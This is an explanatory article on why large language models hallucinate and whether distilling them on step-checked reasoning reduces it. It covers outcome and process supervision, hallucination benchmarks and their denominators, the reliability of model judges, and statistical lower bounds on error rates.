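# Hallucination in large language models and whether distillation with verified reasoning steps reduces it

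## Hallucination, distillation and checked reasoning steps

Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are programs that learn to produce text from very large collections of it. They answer questions, summarise documents and solve mathematical problems. Some of what they write is false but reads as fluently and confidently as the rest. Researchers call these errors hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

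A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. Alansari and Luqman (2025) define it similarly in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, as fluent text that is inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence. A short story does not count, because it is not presented as fact. Neither does an abstention, in which the model declines to answer or says that it does not know. The definition does not depend on intent. In *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, a survey of 312 papers and reports, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) reserve "deception" for cases with evidence of goal-directed concealment, and a false answer alone is not such evidence, even when the model persists in it.

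Developers often train a small model on text that a larger model wrote, and any false statements in that text become part of the small model's training data. One proposed remedy is to check the larger model's reasoning step by step and train the small model only on reasoning that passes. Whether this reduces hallucination depends a good deal on the kind of hallucination.

### Three kinds of hallucination

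Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Saudi Arabia and it answers "Jeddah" instead of Riyadh. The model had no document to consult, so it recalled this false fact from its weights, the billions of adjustable numbers set during training. Answering from the weights is called factual recall. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, a 2026 survey, describes contradiction of established knowledge as the most common kind of hallucination. The survey also counts fabrication as hallucination. A fabrication is a claim that looks factual but that no real-world evidence can confirm.

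A different error arises when the model does have a source. Alansari and Luqman give the example of a passage that says plastic pollution harms marine life and disrupts ocean ecosystems. When asked what harm plastic does, the model answers that it disrupts recycling in cities. This may well be true, but the passage does not support it. Yu and colleagues make the general point that when the task is to answer from a given document, a true statement can still be unsupported. Whether such a statement is a hallucination therefore depends on the task as well as on whether it is true.

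The remaining kind of hallucination is a false step in a derivation. A model that calculates 5 + 5 × 5 as 50 instead of 30 has added before multiplying, and no missing fact explains the mistake. *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) attributes factual errors mainly to missing or wrong knowledge, and logical errors mainly to faults in carrying out the reasoning.

Others classify errors differently. Alansari and Luqman group logical contradictions with departures from a source, and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, called logical mistakes hallucinations when it wrote about errors in mathematics in 2023. The label matters because a developer who reports that a training method "reduces hallucination" may have measured only mistakes in algebra. A reader who has the Jeddah kind of error in mind would then overestimate what the method has been shown to do.

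One answer can also contain several kinds of error. A model may reason correctly from a false premise, or draw an invalid conclusion from true premises. Yu and colleagues record these separately because correcting a false premise requires evidence, while correcting an invalid inference requires fixing the reasoning step.

### How a language model learns

Training usually begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. The model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the training procedure then adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. The resulting model can continue almost any passage plausibly, but not always correctly. Kalai and colleagues argue that, for statistical reasons, a model would make some errors even if its training text contained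 none.

Fine-tuning on examples comes next. It works in much the same way, but uses a smaller set of demonstrations, such as questions paired with good answers, which the model learns to imitate.

In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model writes its own attempts. Each attempt gets a numerical score, the reward, and training makes attempts with higher rewards more probable. In mathematics and programming the reward can be verifiable, meaning that it can be checked against something outside the model. *FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual rule, which gives a reward of 1 if the final answer matches the known correct one and −1 if it does not. This matters for hallucination because the program that assigns the reward checks only the final answer, but training raises or lowers the probability of the whole attempt, including everything the model wrote before the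 answer.

Many current models write lengthy reasoning before their final answer. This reasoning is called a trace, and a separately checkable part of it is a step. A trace is text like any other output, and Yu and colleagues warn that it is not necessarily a transcript of the computation that produced the answer. Checking the steps shows whether the written statements are true, but not whether the model used them to reach its answer.

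### Distillation

In distillation, a student model, usually the smaller of the two, learns from a teacher model. The student learns to reproduce either the teacher's text or the probabilities that the teacher gives to each possible next token.

Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation*, trace the classical form of distillation to a 2015 paper by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean. In their example, the ordinary training label for a picture of a cat is just "cat". A teacher model might instead assign 72% to cat, 20% to fox, 6% to dog and 2% to rabbit, and a student that matches those numbers also learns that this animal looks more like a fox than a rabbit. With language models, distillation also uses whole answers and traces. According to *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026), developers now routinely fine-tune smaller open models on traces sampled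 from the most capable models.

Developers distil models mainly to cut costs. A large model needs expensive hardware every time it answers, while a smaller student model can run on much less. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) is mostly a complaint about competitors who distil its models without permission, but it describes the technique itself as legitimate and says that leading laboratories routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. In a Reuters investigation published as The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a former Alibaba engineer said the attraction was being able to reuse the result of one expensive query. The report describes researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University who, in 2024, selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them, producing 10,750 training examples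 in two languages. The student keeps only selected skills from its teacher, and the same report notes that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities.

Traces are especially valuable as training material. Florian Tramèr, a security researcher at ETH Zurich quoted in Mint's *Here's why AI model distillation has gained spotlight in AI race*, compares them with the worked solutions in a mathematics book, because a reader who sees every step learns to solve problems far more easily than one who sees only the answers. But if a worked solution contains a mistake, the reader studies the mistake too. Ordinary training on a complete trace raises the probability that the student model assigns to each token in it, whether the sentence is true or false.

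### Checking the answer and checking the steps

A verifier determines which reasoning traces are good enough to learn from, or which attempts deserve a reward. It may be a rule, a program, a search of sources or another model. Outcome supervision is a training signal that depends only on whether the final answer is right, while process supervision depends on whether the individual steps are right.

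A piece of school arithmetic separates the two. The question is to write 16/64 in its lowest terms, and the trace runs as follows.

1. The digit 6 appears in both the numerator and the denominator.
2. A digit that appears in both cancels, so 16/64 = 1/4.
3. The answer is 1/4.

The answer is correct, since dividing 16 and 64 by 16 gives 1 and 4. But the second step is invalid, because the same rule would reduce 26/64 to 2/4, when the right answer is 13/32.

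Under outcome supervision, the verifier passes the trace because its answer, 1/4, matches the answer key. The false rule about cancelling digits then enters the training data with full credit. Under process supervision, the verifier checks each line. It accepts the first, a true remark about the digits, and marks the second as false. A developer can then discard the trace, which is called filtering, or reduce its reward. If a trace used the same rule on 26/64, both methods would detect an error, but only process supervision would locate it.

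The fraction comes from *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), in which four annotators sorted the ways a small model reached correct answers by unsound reasoning. Numerical coincidences like this one accounted for 22 cases. In the largest group, with 34 cases, the model used an operation without checking its preconditions, such as dividing by *x* without ruling out that *x* is zero. In another 21, the model simply wrote down the right result after some confused working.

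Ding and colleagues examined three models on a set of mathematics problems and found an invalid step in 20% to 40% of the attempts that ended in the right answer. The range is rough because another language model judged the steps. Some of the judges they tried were too strict and treated an unsimplified fraction as an error, although stronger ones did better. Mang and colleagues collected 32 questions on which their small model had reached right answers only through unsound reasoning, and gave them to leading models of 2025. The reasoning was unsound in 4 of 29 solutions from OpenAI's GPT-5 and 12 of 25 from its o4-mini. These results show that the problem persists in strong models, but they are weak evidence of how common it is in ordinary use, because the questions had already drawn unsound solutions from the small model.

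This also happens outside mathematics. *Gazal-R1* (2025), which describes training a medical model on multiple-choice questions, reports that the model can reach the correct answer through illogical or factually wrong reasoning. A verifier that checks only the final answer cannot detect these errors.

### Why checked steps are attractive, and where they may not help

A student imitates what it trains on. Selecting traces by their final answers can leave many false steps in the training data, at least if a teacher's output contains them at rates similar to those Ding and colleagues found. Checking the steps and removing the false ones would give the student fewer falsehoods to copy, so it should produce fewer of its own. In an encouraging early result, OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) reported that models trained on step-by-step labels were better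 at picking out correct solutions to mathematics problems than models trained on final answers alone.

The weak point is the inference from "fewer false steps" to "fewer hallucinations". A verifier can use the rules of algebra to check whether a step follows from the lines above it, but most facts can't be derived from earlier steps. Kalai and colleagues use birthdays as their example of arbitrary facts, where the data hold no pattern to learn. No chain of valid inferences leads to Adam Kalai's birthday, so a model can only know the date if it has stored it. If its whole trace is "Kalai was born on 3 July", the only step is also the answer, and process supervision adds nothing to outcome supervision.

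Longer traces on factual questions can contain false statements for a step checker to catch. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, give an example in which the correct answer is Mount Everest, but the model first writes that Everest is in Arizona and is 3,000 metres tall, then retracts both claims. Trying out a wrong idea and abandoning it is useful in mathematics, but here it fills the trace with false statements, and an outcome reward reinforces all of them because the final answer is right.

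In the six open models that Atmakuru and Goyal trained, between 25% and 55% of the sentences in the models' reasoning contained a false fact, as judged by GPT-4.1-mini, which compared the claims with reference stories or material from the internet. On trivia questions, the share was 42% for a model with 4 billion weights and 27% for one from the same family with 14 billion. This is discouraging for anyone who wants a small student, although the gap was narrower on questions about a set of stories, at 50% for the smaller model and 44% for the larger.

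Unlike checking algebra, checking the claim about Arizona requires a verifier to look it up, which works only if a source exists, the search finds it, and the source is right. Yu and colleagues point out that in an open search, failing to find support does not show that a claim is false. Even a perfect filter only removes false statements from the training data. It does not give the student facts it has never stored or, by itself, teach the student to abstain when it lacks them. The student could therefore make fewer errors in its derivations and still invent birthdays as often as before. OpenAI acknowledged a narrower doubt in 2023, when it said that nobody knew how far its results would generalize beyond mathematics.

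Anyone training such a student, or judging a claim that the training worked, first needs to measure how often the model hallucinates before and after training, counting the three kinds separately. The next step is to look for causes in pretraining, scoring and the teacher's text. After that, the developer should choose what the student will learn from the teacher and build the checks, starting with derivations, which have firm rules, and then factual claims, which mostly do not. The developer can then generate and filter traces, train the student with rewards for correct steps, and teach it when not to answer. The final step is to test whether errors fell or only changed type, for example from false steps to false facts, or from wrong answers to needless refusals.

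## Measuring hallucination before and after training

A baseline records how often a student model hallucinates before it is trained on any of the teacher's text. The developer gives the model a fixed set of questions, saves every reply, trains the model, and then asks the same questions under the same instructions. If the instructions change between the two runs, the developer can't separate the effect of the training from the effect of the prompt, because a model told to answer only when it is confident will usually abstain more often than one without that instruction.

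### Three error rates that can disagree

With short factual questions, each reply is correct, wrong or an abstention. The number of wrong replies means little until someone divides it by a total, and three totals are in common use:

- **All questions.** This rate is the chance that a question gets a false answer.
- **Attempted questions**, which leaves out abstentions. This rate is the chance that an answer is false, given that the model offers one.
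- **Questions not answered correctly**, which leaves out correct replies. This rate shows how often the model says something false when it fails to give the right answer.

Suppose a developer puts 1,000 questions to a base model and then to two students, A and B, trained from it in different ways.

| | Base model | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 300 | 300 | 400 |
| Wrong | 500 | 250 | 500 |
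| Abstained | 200 | 450 | 100 |
| Wrong among all | 500/1,000 = 50.0% | 250/1,000 = 25.0% | 500/1,000 = 50.0% |
| Wrong among attempted | 500/800 = 62.5% | 250/550 = 45.5% | 500/900 = 55.6% |
| Wrong among not correct | 500/700 = 71.4% | 250/700 = 35.7% | 500/600 = 83.3% |

Student A improves on every rate, although it answers no more questions correctly than the base model did. It abstains more.

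Student B is harder to judge because its developer could truthfully report that hallucination stayed the same, fell by 7 points or rose by 12. B gives 500 wrong answers, as many as the base model. They make up a smaller share of its attempts because it attempts 100 more questions. They make up a larger share of the questions it fails to answer correctly, because that total fell from 700 to 600. A reader who sees only one percentage should therefore ask for the numbers of correct answers, wrong answers and unanswered questions, from which all the rates can be calculated.

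The total counts don't show which answers changed. B may have turned 100 abstentions into correct answers and changed nothing else. Or it may have corrected 100 of the base model's errors and given wrong answers to 100 questions that the base model declined. Both cases produce the same totals, but only the second includes 100 new hallucinations. To tell them apart, the developer has to compare the two runs question by question.

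The measured hallucination rate can also change by chance. For a rate near 50% on 1,000 questions, the 95% margin of error is about 3 percentage points either way, so a fall of one or two points is weak evidence that training helped.

### Expected calibration error

These rates count a hesitant wrong answer the same as a confident one. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right, and measuring it requires a confidence score for each answer. A developer can compute the score from the model's token probabilities or ask the model for it. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models, describes an exam called HLE-Diamond whose prompt asks for an explanation, an answer and a confidence score.

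The expected calibration error (ECE) summarises the result. The developer sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

If the base model reports 90% confidence on 400 of its 800 attempted answers and gets 200 of those right, its accuracy on them is 50%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 40 points. If it reports 45% confidence on the other 400 and gets 100 right, its accuracy is 25% and the gap is 20 points. Each group holds half the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 20 = 30 points.

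A model can have a low ECE and still hallucinate often, so ECE can supplement the counts but not replace them. If the model reported 37.5% confidence on all 800 answers, its ECE would be zero, because 300 of the 800 (37.5%) are right, but the other 500 would still be false. The badly calibrated version might even be more useful, because a developer could make it abstain below 50% confidence, which would remove 300 wrong answers and 100 right ones. No cut-off could separate right answers from wrong ones if the model gave them all the same confidence.

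### Short factual questions: SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience

SimpleQA, from OpenAI, tests factual recall with short questions that each have a single, indisputable answer and were collected to be hard for GPT-4 (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*). A grader marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted, which gives the three counts above. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that the set has 4,326 questions and that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, leading models of 2024, got fewer than 40% of them right.

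SimpleQA is now too easy for models with web search. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5-thinking with search scored 95.1%, and that about 3% of the benchmark's own answers are probably wrong. SimpleQA can still show what a small student model recalls from its weights if the student has no search tool.

AA-Omniscience, which Artificial Analysis launched in November 2025, covers 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) gave models no tools and told them that abstaining was better than answering wrongly. Their grader has a fourth category, "partially correct", for answers that are accurate but not precise enough. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8, so "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is wrong.

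The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by all replies that are not fully correct. This matches the last row of the table, except that the denominator also includes partial answers. The benchmark's main score, originally called the Omniscience Index and now the Net Score, is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. In the example above, the base model would score −20, student A +5 and student B −10. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that abstained from every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth among 36 models at launch.

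The choice of denominator can reverse a comparison between real models. At launch, Jackson and colleagues reported a hallucination rate of 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, and 81% for GPT-5 at high reasoning effort. But Haiku answered only 16% of the questions correctly, compared with 39% for GPT-5. These figures imply that Haiku was wrong on about 22% of all questions and GPT-5 on about 49%. Haiku was far better at declining to answer, but leaving partial answers aside, both models were wrong in slightly more than half of the answers they gave.

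Press reports seldom explain the denominator of the hallucination rate, but *GPT-5.5 на вершине рейтинга ИИ* (2026), a Russian-language news item from bb.lv, does. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on the benchmark, 57%, and a hallucination rate of 86%. That rate applies only to the 43% of questions the model did not answer correctly, so it was wrong on about 37% of all questions.

On 27 October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 1.1 of the test, which has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. The company removed the questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, revised ambiguous ones and added new ones. Most models score lower on the new set, and Artificial Analysis warns against comparing scores from the two versions. A developer who measured a baseline on the old questions would have to measure it again on the new ones.

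Around the start of November 2026, Artificial Analysis' benchmark results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with the highest Net Score, 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. The lowest hallucination rates were 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Carbon and 14% for Command A+. These results predate GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which thezvi discussed in late November in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

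Among the leaders, Carbon answered fewer questions correctly than Fable 5.1 but made far fewer false statements. Fable's accuracy of 68% and Net Score of 46 imply that it answered about 22% of all questions wrongly. Carbon's Net Score and hallucination rate imply that it answered about 59% correctly and 4.6% wrongly.

*Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) attributed its figure to a 7 November update of the benchmark, but Artificial Analysis' own page gave Carbon 11%. Unless Artificial Analysis revised the result in between, Voss may have given Carbon Argon's rate, or reported something close to Carbon's share of wrong answers among all questions. The 11% figure is safer to cite.

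Anyone can run the published part of version 1.1. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average. But in distillation, if the teacher's text includes answers to the public questions, the student can improve on the test without becoming more reliable elsewhere. The developer should therefore keep some questions out of the prompts sent to the teacher. Some of these held-out questions should be easy enough for the base model to answer, because the test can't show much loss of knowledge if the student starts with very few correct answers.

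### Scoring the claims in a long answer

A long answer may contain twenty claims, three of them false, so neither "correct" nor "wrong" describes it well. Claim-level scoring splits the answer into claims that a verifier can check one at a time. The hallucination rate is the number of false or unsupported claims divided by the number of checkable claims.

The measured hallucination rate also depends on the averaging method. Suppose one answer has eight claims, two of them false, and another has two claims, both true. Pooling the claims gives 2 out of 10, or 20%. Averaging the rates of the two answers gives 12.5%, and the share of answers with at least one false claim is 50%. A student that learned to write shorter answers could lower that last figure without becoming more accurate per claim. The developer should therefore also record how many true claims each model makes.

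A model that answers short questions correctly may still make errors in longer answers. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) describes a test that asks a model five short questions separately, then combines them into one long query and checks whether the answers match. A student model that will write paragraphs in use needs a baseline measured on paragraph-length answers.

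HalluHard applies claim-level scoring to conversations. Fan and colleagues wrote 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. The instructions require the model being tested to cite a source for its factual claims.

A judging program then extracts the claims and searches for evidence in up to five rounds per claim. It opens web pages and PDFs, selects the most relevant passages and asks GPT-5-mini whether the cited source exists and matches its description, and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. For programming, where citations are rare, the judge checks the whole reply for packages, imports or functions that do not exist. To limit costs, Fan and colleagues tested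 100 opening questions in each of the other three fields and judged five claims per reply, or at most 1,500 claims per field.

Their results, from February 2026, show that the larger models in a family hallucinated less. Averaged over the four fields and without web search, the hallucination rate was 85.1% for GPT-5-nano, 75.9% for GPT-5-mini and 71.8% for GPT-5. In Anthropic's 4.5 series, it was 79.5% for Haiku, 65.6% for Sonnet and 60.0% for Opus. These comparisons do not isolate size, because models sold under one name can also differ in their training. But they suggest that a developer should compare a student with itself before training as well as with its teacher, because a small student may hallucinate more than a large teacher even if the training helped.

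Haiku's hallucination rate also depended heavily on the test. It was low on AA-Omniscience, where the model could decline to answer. HalluHard requires a detailed, referenced answer, and Fan and colleagues found that models abstained much more often on short questions than in long replies. Training a student model to decline trivia questions may therefore do little to reduce hallucination in its long answers.

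Web search roughly halved the rate for Claude Opus 4.5, from 60.0% to 30.2%, the best result in the study. Most of the remaining trouble came from sources that exist but do not support the claim. On research questions the two failures look like this:

| | Source missing or misdescribed | Source does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
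| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

With search, GPT-5.2-thinking nearly always cited a real paper, but about half its claims lacked support in the paper it cited. A check that only confirms references exist would miss most of these errors. Fan and colleagues suggest that training data contains a paper's title far more often than its details, because titles appear all over the internet while details usually appear only in the full text. The models also could not open PDFs directly from the links that search returned, which added to the problem.

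Several other findings affect how to set up a baseline:

- Errors accumulated over a conversation when the task required citations. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in the first turn came back in later turns, so a test with one question per conversation can miss errors that appear in use.
- Reasoning helped some models, but unevenly. On legal cases GPT-5.2 went from 46.4% without reasoning to 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. DeepSeek's reasoning and non-reasoning models barely differed. The developer needs the same reasoning setting in both runs.
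- In a separate test of 350 short questions, models often abstained when asked about invented artworks and papers but guessed about real, obscure ones. Trick questions about things that do not exist can therefore make a model look more cautious than it is.

None of these benchmarks counts false steps in a derivation. Fan and colleagues deliberately exclude them, classing "1 + 1 = 3" as faulty reasoning rather than hallucination. The developer also needs a sample of traces from before and after training, with a verifier's judgement on each step, to cover the third kind of hallucination. The step error rate is the share of judged steps that contain a false claim.

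### How reliable are model judges?

Language models do nearly all of this grading, and they are better at some kinds than others. Comparing a short reply with a known answer is fairly easy. Even so, Jackson and colleagues tried several models as graders and chose Gemini 2.5 Flash because it agreed best with people. Version 1.1 uses GPT-5.6 Luna instead. A developer who changes graders between the runs before and after training may conclude that the student got worse when the new grader is only stricter.

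Deciding whether a source supports a claim is harder. SAFE, an earlier program that many studies use, reads only short extracts from a search engine, and Fan and colleagues argue that it can miss evidence in a table or footnote. They had two postgraduate students check more than 120 claims from ten research answers, which took around ten hours. The students agreed 92.5% of the time on whether the source supported the claim. HalluHard's judge matched their consensus on 87.9% of claims and SAFE on 81.8%. Agreement with the students was higher on whether the source was real and correctly described, at 97.0% for HalluHard's judge and 94.0% for SAFE.

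HalluHard's judge disagreed with people on about one in eight of the claims that mattered most. The check was also small, so the 87.9% agreement rate could easily be off by five or six percentage points, and the gap between the two judges comes to about seven claims. All ten answers came from the research questions, which leaves the judge's accuracy on legal and medical claims less certain.

Judging errors can distort the measured change in hallucination even when the judge's error rates are the same for both models. Suppose a judge misses 10% of false claims and wrongly flags 15% of true ones. If 40% of the base model's claims are false, the judge reports 0.40 × 90% + 0.60 × 15% = 45%. If training cuts the true rate to 20%, the judge reports 30%, so a real fall of 20 points appears as 15. The judge may also make different mistakes on the two models, for example by missing more false claims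 from a student model that has picked up its teacher's polished style. Part of the measured improvement would then come from the change in style.

Human reviewers can check a sample of the judge's decisions to estimate these errors and correct for them. They should see claims from both models in random order, without knowing which model wrote each claim or what the judge decided. The sample must include claims the judge passed, because reviewing only flagged claims can't reveal the false ones it missed. The developer can then calculate the judge's two error rates separately for the base model and the student. If the error rates differ between the two models by about as much as the hallucination rate fell, the fall is not yet evidence that the training worked.

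## How pretraining and scoring produce false answers

Both the teacher and the student hallucinate before distillation. Kalai and colleagues trace this to two stages of ordinary training. Pretraining produces a model that makes false statements about facts it had no way to learn. Later training could teach the model to abstain instead, but most tests reward guessing.

### From writing text to judging it

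A language model that answers "I don't know" to everything never makes a false statement, and neither does one that only copies passages from an error-free training text. But pretraining aims to match the probabilities of ordinary text, including text outside the training data, and both models fail at this. Kalai and colleagues therefore set out to show that a model that does match those probabilities will also make false statements.

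Their proof compares writing with an easier task, which they call Is-It-Valid. A classifier, a program that sorts items into groups, receives a mixture of statements. Half are valid statements from the training text, such as "There are 2 D's in LADDER". The other half are random picks from all the plausible errors, such as "There is 1 G in CAT". Any language model can act as the classifier because it gives each statement a probability. It accepts a statement as valid if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors, and rejects it otherwise. The result is a lower bound on how often the model writes something false:

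error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, the difference between how often the model writes statements from the accepted group and how often they appear in the training text.

The bound follows from the two ways in which the classifier can go wrong:

- **It accepts errors.** Each accepted error has a probability above 1/|E|. If the model accepts a tenth of all errors, it must therefore write one of them at least a tenth of the time.
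- **It rejects valid statements.** Suppose the rejected statements make up a fifth of the training text. Apart from the gap δ, the model must then spend a fifth of its own output on rejected statements. Valid ones can account for at most |V|/|E| of that output, because there are only |V| of them and each has a probability of 1/|E| or less. The rest are errors.

Adding the two shares gives the bound. The factor of 2 appears because each kind of statement fills only half of the test.

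For birthdays, the bound is almost exact. Suppose a model has learned nothing about the birthdays of a group of people and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates for each person. Every statement's probability then falls just below the threshold, so the model rejects them all. Half the statements are true, so its misclassification rate is 50%. No statement is above the threshold, so δ is zero, and there are 364 wrong dates for each right one. The bound is therefore 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

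The bound is much weaker when a question has few possible wrong answers. A true-or-false question has one valid answer and one error, so |V|/|E| equals 1 and cancels the rest of the bound. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for multiple-choice questions.

The argument also depends on δ being small, and pretraining tends to make it small. If a model gave the accepted statements too little probability overall, scaling up all their probabilities would improve its predictions of the training text, so training would already have moved the weights in that direction. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions fit this account, since the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

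### Facts that appear once

Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved an earlier version for one type of fact in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). They separated arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, from systematic ones, such as 572 < 120523, which a model can work out from a general rule. Their proof gives no statistical reason for hallucinating about systematic facts. For arbitrary facts, a calibrated model's hallucination rate is roughly the chance that the next fact in the text is missing from the training data.

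The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next fact in a text will be new from the share of mentions that are of facts appearing exactly once. Suppose a text mentions ten birthdays: Einstein's five times, Marie Curie's twice, and those of three other people once each. Three of the ten mentions are of people who appear only once, so the chance that the next mention is of someone new is about 30%. A model that imitates this text will also write about new people around 30% of the time, and nearly all the birthdays it gives them will be wrong.

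Kalai and colleagues extended the result in 2025 to models that receive questions and may abstain. They use the singleton rate, which is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples, N. With at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question, 364 for a birthday. The paper's headline example is that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model (one that has had only pretraining) should hallucinate on at least 20% of them. That reading leaves out the correction terms, which are large unless there are many examples. With a singleton rate of 20% and δ = 0, the bound works out as follows:

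| Training examples | 2/\|E\| | (35 + 6 ln N)/√N | Lower bound on error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 90.3 points | none |
| 1 million | 0.5 points | 11.8 points | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 0.5 points | 1.5 points | 18.0% |

Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model need not do much worse than this. By their formula, an algorithm trained on 100 million examples can achieve an error rate of at most 20.1%. The singleton rate therefore estimates the error rate well for a large body of arbitrary facts but poorly for a small specialist collection.

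The bound applies when questions come up as often as they do in the training text. A test that asked only about obscure people would produce more errors. The bound also assumes that the training text contains no falsehoods. Models repeat some of the falsehoods in real training text, so real error rates may be higher still.

The 2025 proof also assumes that each correct answer is chosen at random, so no other fact gives a hint. This sometimes makes the problem look harder than it is. *Innovation* (2026) examines the corresponding assumption in the 2023 proof, that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, and a weaker version in which the probabilities may differ by a limited factor. Real facts can violate the strict version. For example, someone called Noelle is more likely than most people to have a December birthday, and a model that has learned such patterns will guess wrong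 slightly less often.

### Errors when the model has the facts

A model can give a false answer because it handles a task poorly, not only because it lacks facts. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The model receives the word as tokens such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", which hides individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly counted one. If the two models had similar training data, as Kalai and colleagues assume, the difference lies in how well each model handles the task.

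*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models also make errors about facts they can recall. Its 2,925 questions are about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a description that fits both people, adds one fact that rules out one of them, and asks which scientist it describes. In one version the prompt includes only the two names, and in the other it also includes both profiles. Hu and colleagues also asked about the deciding facts separately to check whether the model could recall them.

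| Model | Thinking | Errors, names only | Errors, with profiles | Share of names-only errors where the model knew both facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | low | 23.9% | 0.2% | 60.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | high | 6.2% | 0% | 36.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | none | 37.2% | 3.4% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | reasoning | 10.6% | 0% | 45.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | low | 2.5% | 0% | 78.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | high | 3.1% | 0% | 80.4% |
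| GPT-5.2 | low | 11.8% | 0% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | high | 10.3% | 0% | 53.0% |

Between a third and four fifths of the errors came from models that had answered both separate questions correctly. Some of those answers may have been lucky guesses, but the pattern appears in all four model families. Gemini's low error rates deserve less weight because Gemini helped write the questions.

Hu and colleagues attribute the errors to shortcuts. Physics texts link special relativity to Einstein so often that a model may choose Einstein even for a description of a physicist who did *not* formulate the theory. They also prove that a frequent association can outweigh the correct one, but they assume that the wording of the question does not change the relative weight of the two, which is close to assuming the result.

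The experiments are stronger evidence than the theorem, but they don't show that frequency is the cause. Hu and colleagues could not see the models' training data. Their results also don't fit a simple preference for famous names, because every model made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two. Hu and colleagues suspect that the errors come from associations with particular awards, institutions or fields instead.

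These findings mean that the singleton rate cannot account for all factual errors. They do not contradict Kalai and colleagues, whose bound is only a minimum and who also allow for errors by poor models. Every question in the study had an answer and the model had to choose one, so the results do not show whether it would have abstained if allowed.

### Why guessing pays

The bounds do not make hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers questions using a database of answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, and it satisfies the bound because its δ is large.

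For example, suppose that in the training text 90% of birthday questions get a date and 10% get "I don't know". A model that always answers "I don't know" puts all its probability on a reply that makes up 10% of the text, so δ is 0.9. As a classifier, it rejects all the true dates, so twice its misclassification rate is also 0.9. The two terms cancel, and the bound allows an error rate of zero. In OpenAI's post about the paper, Kalai and colleagues say that accuracy will still never reach 100%, because some questions have no answer that a model could find.

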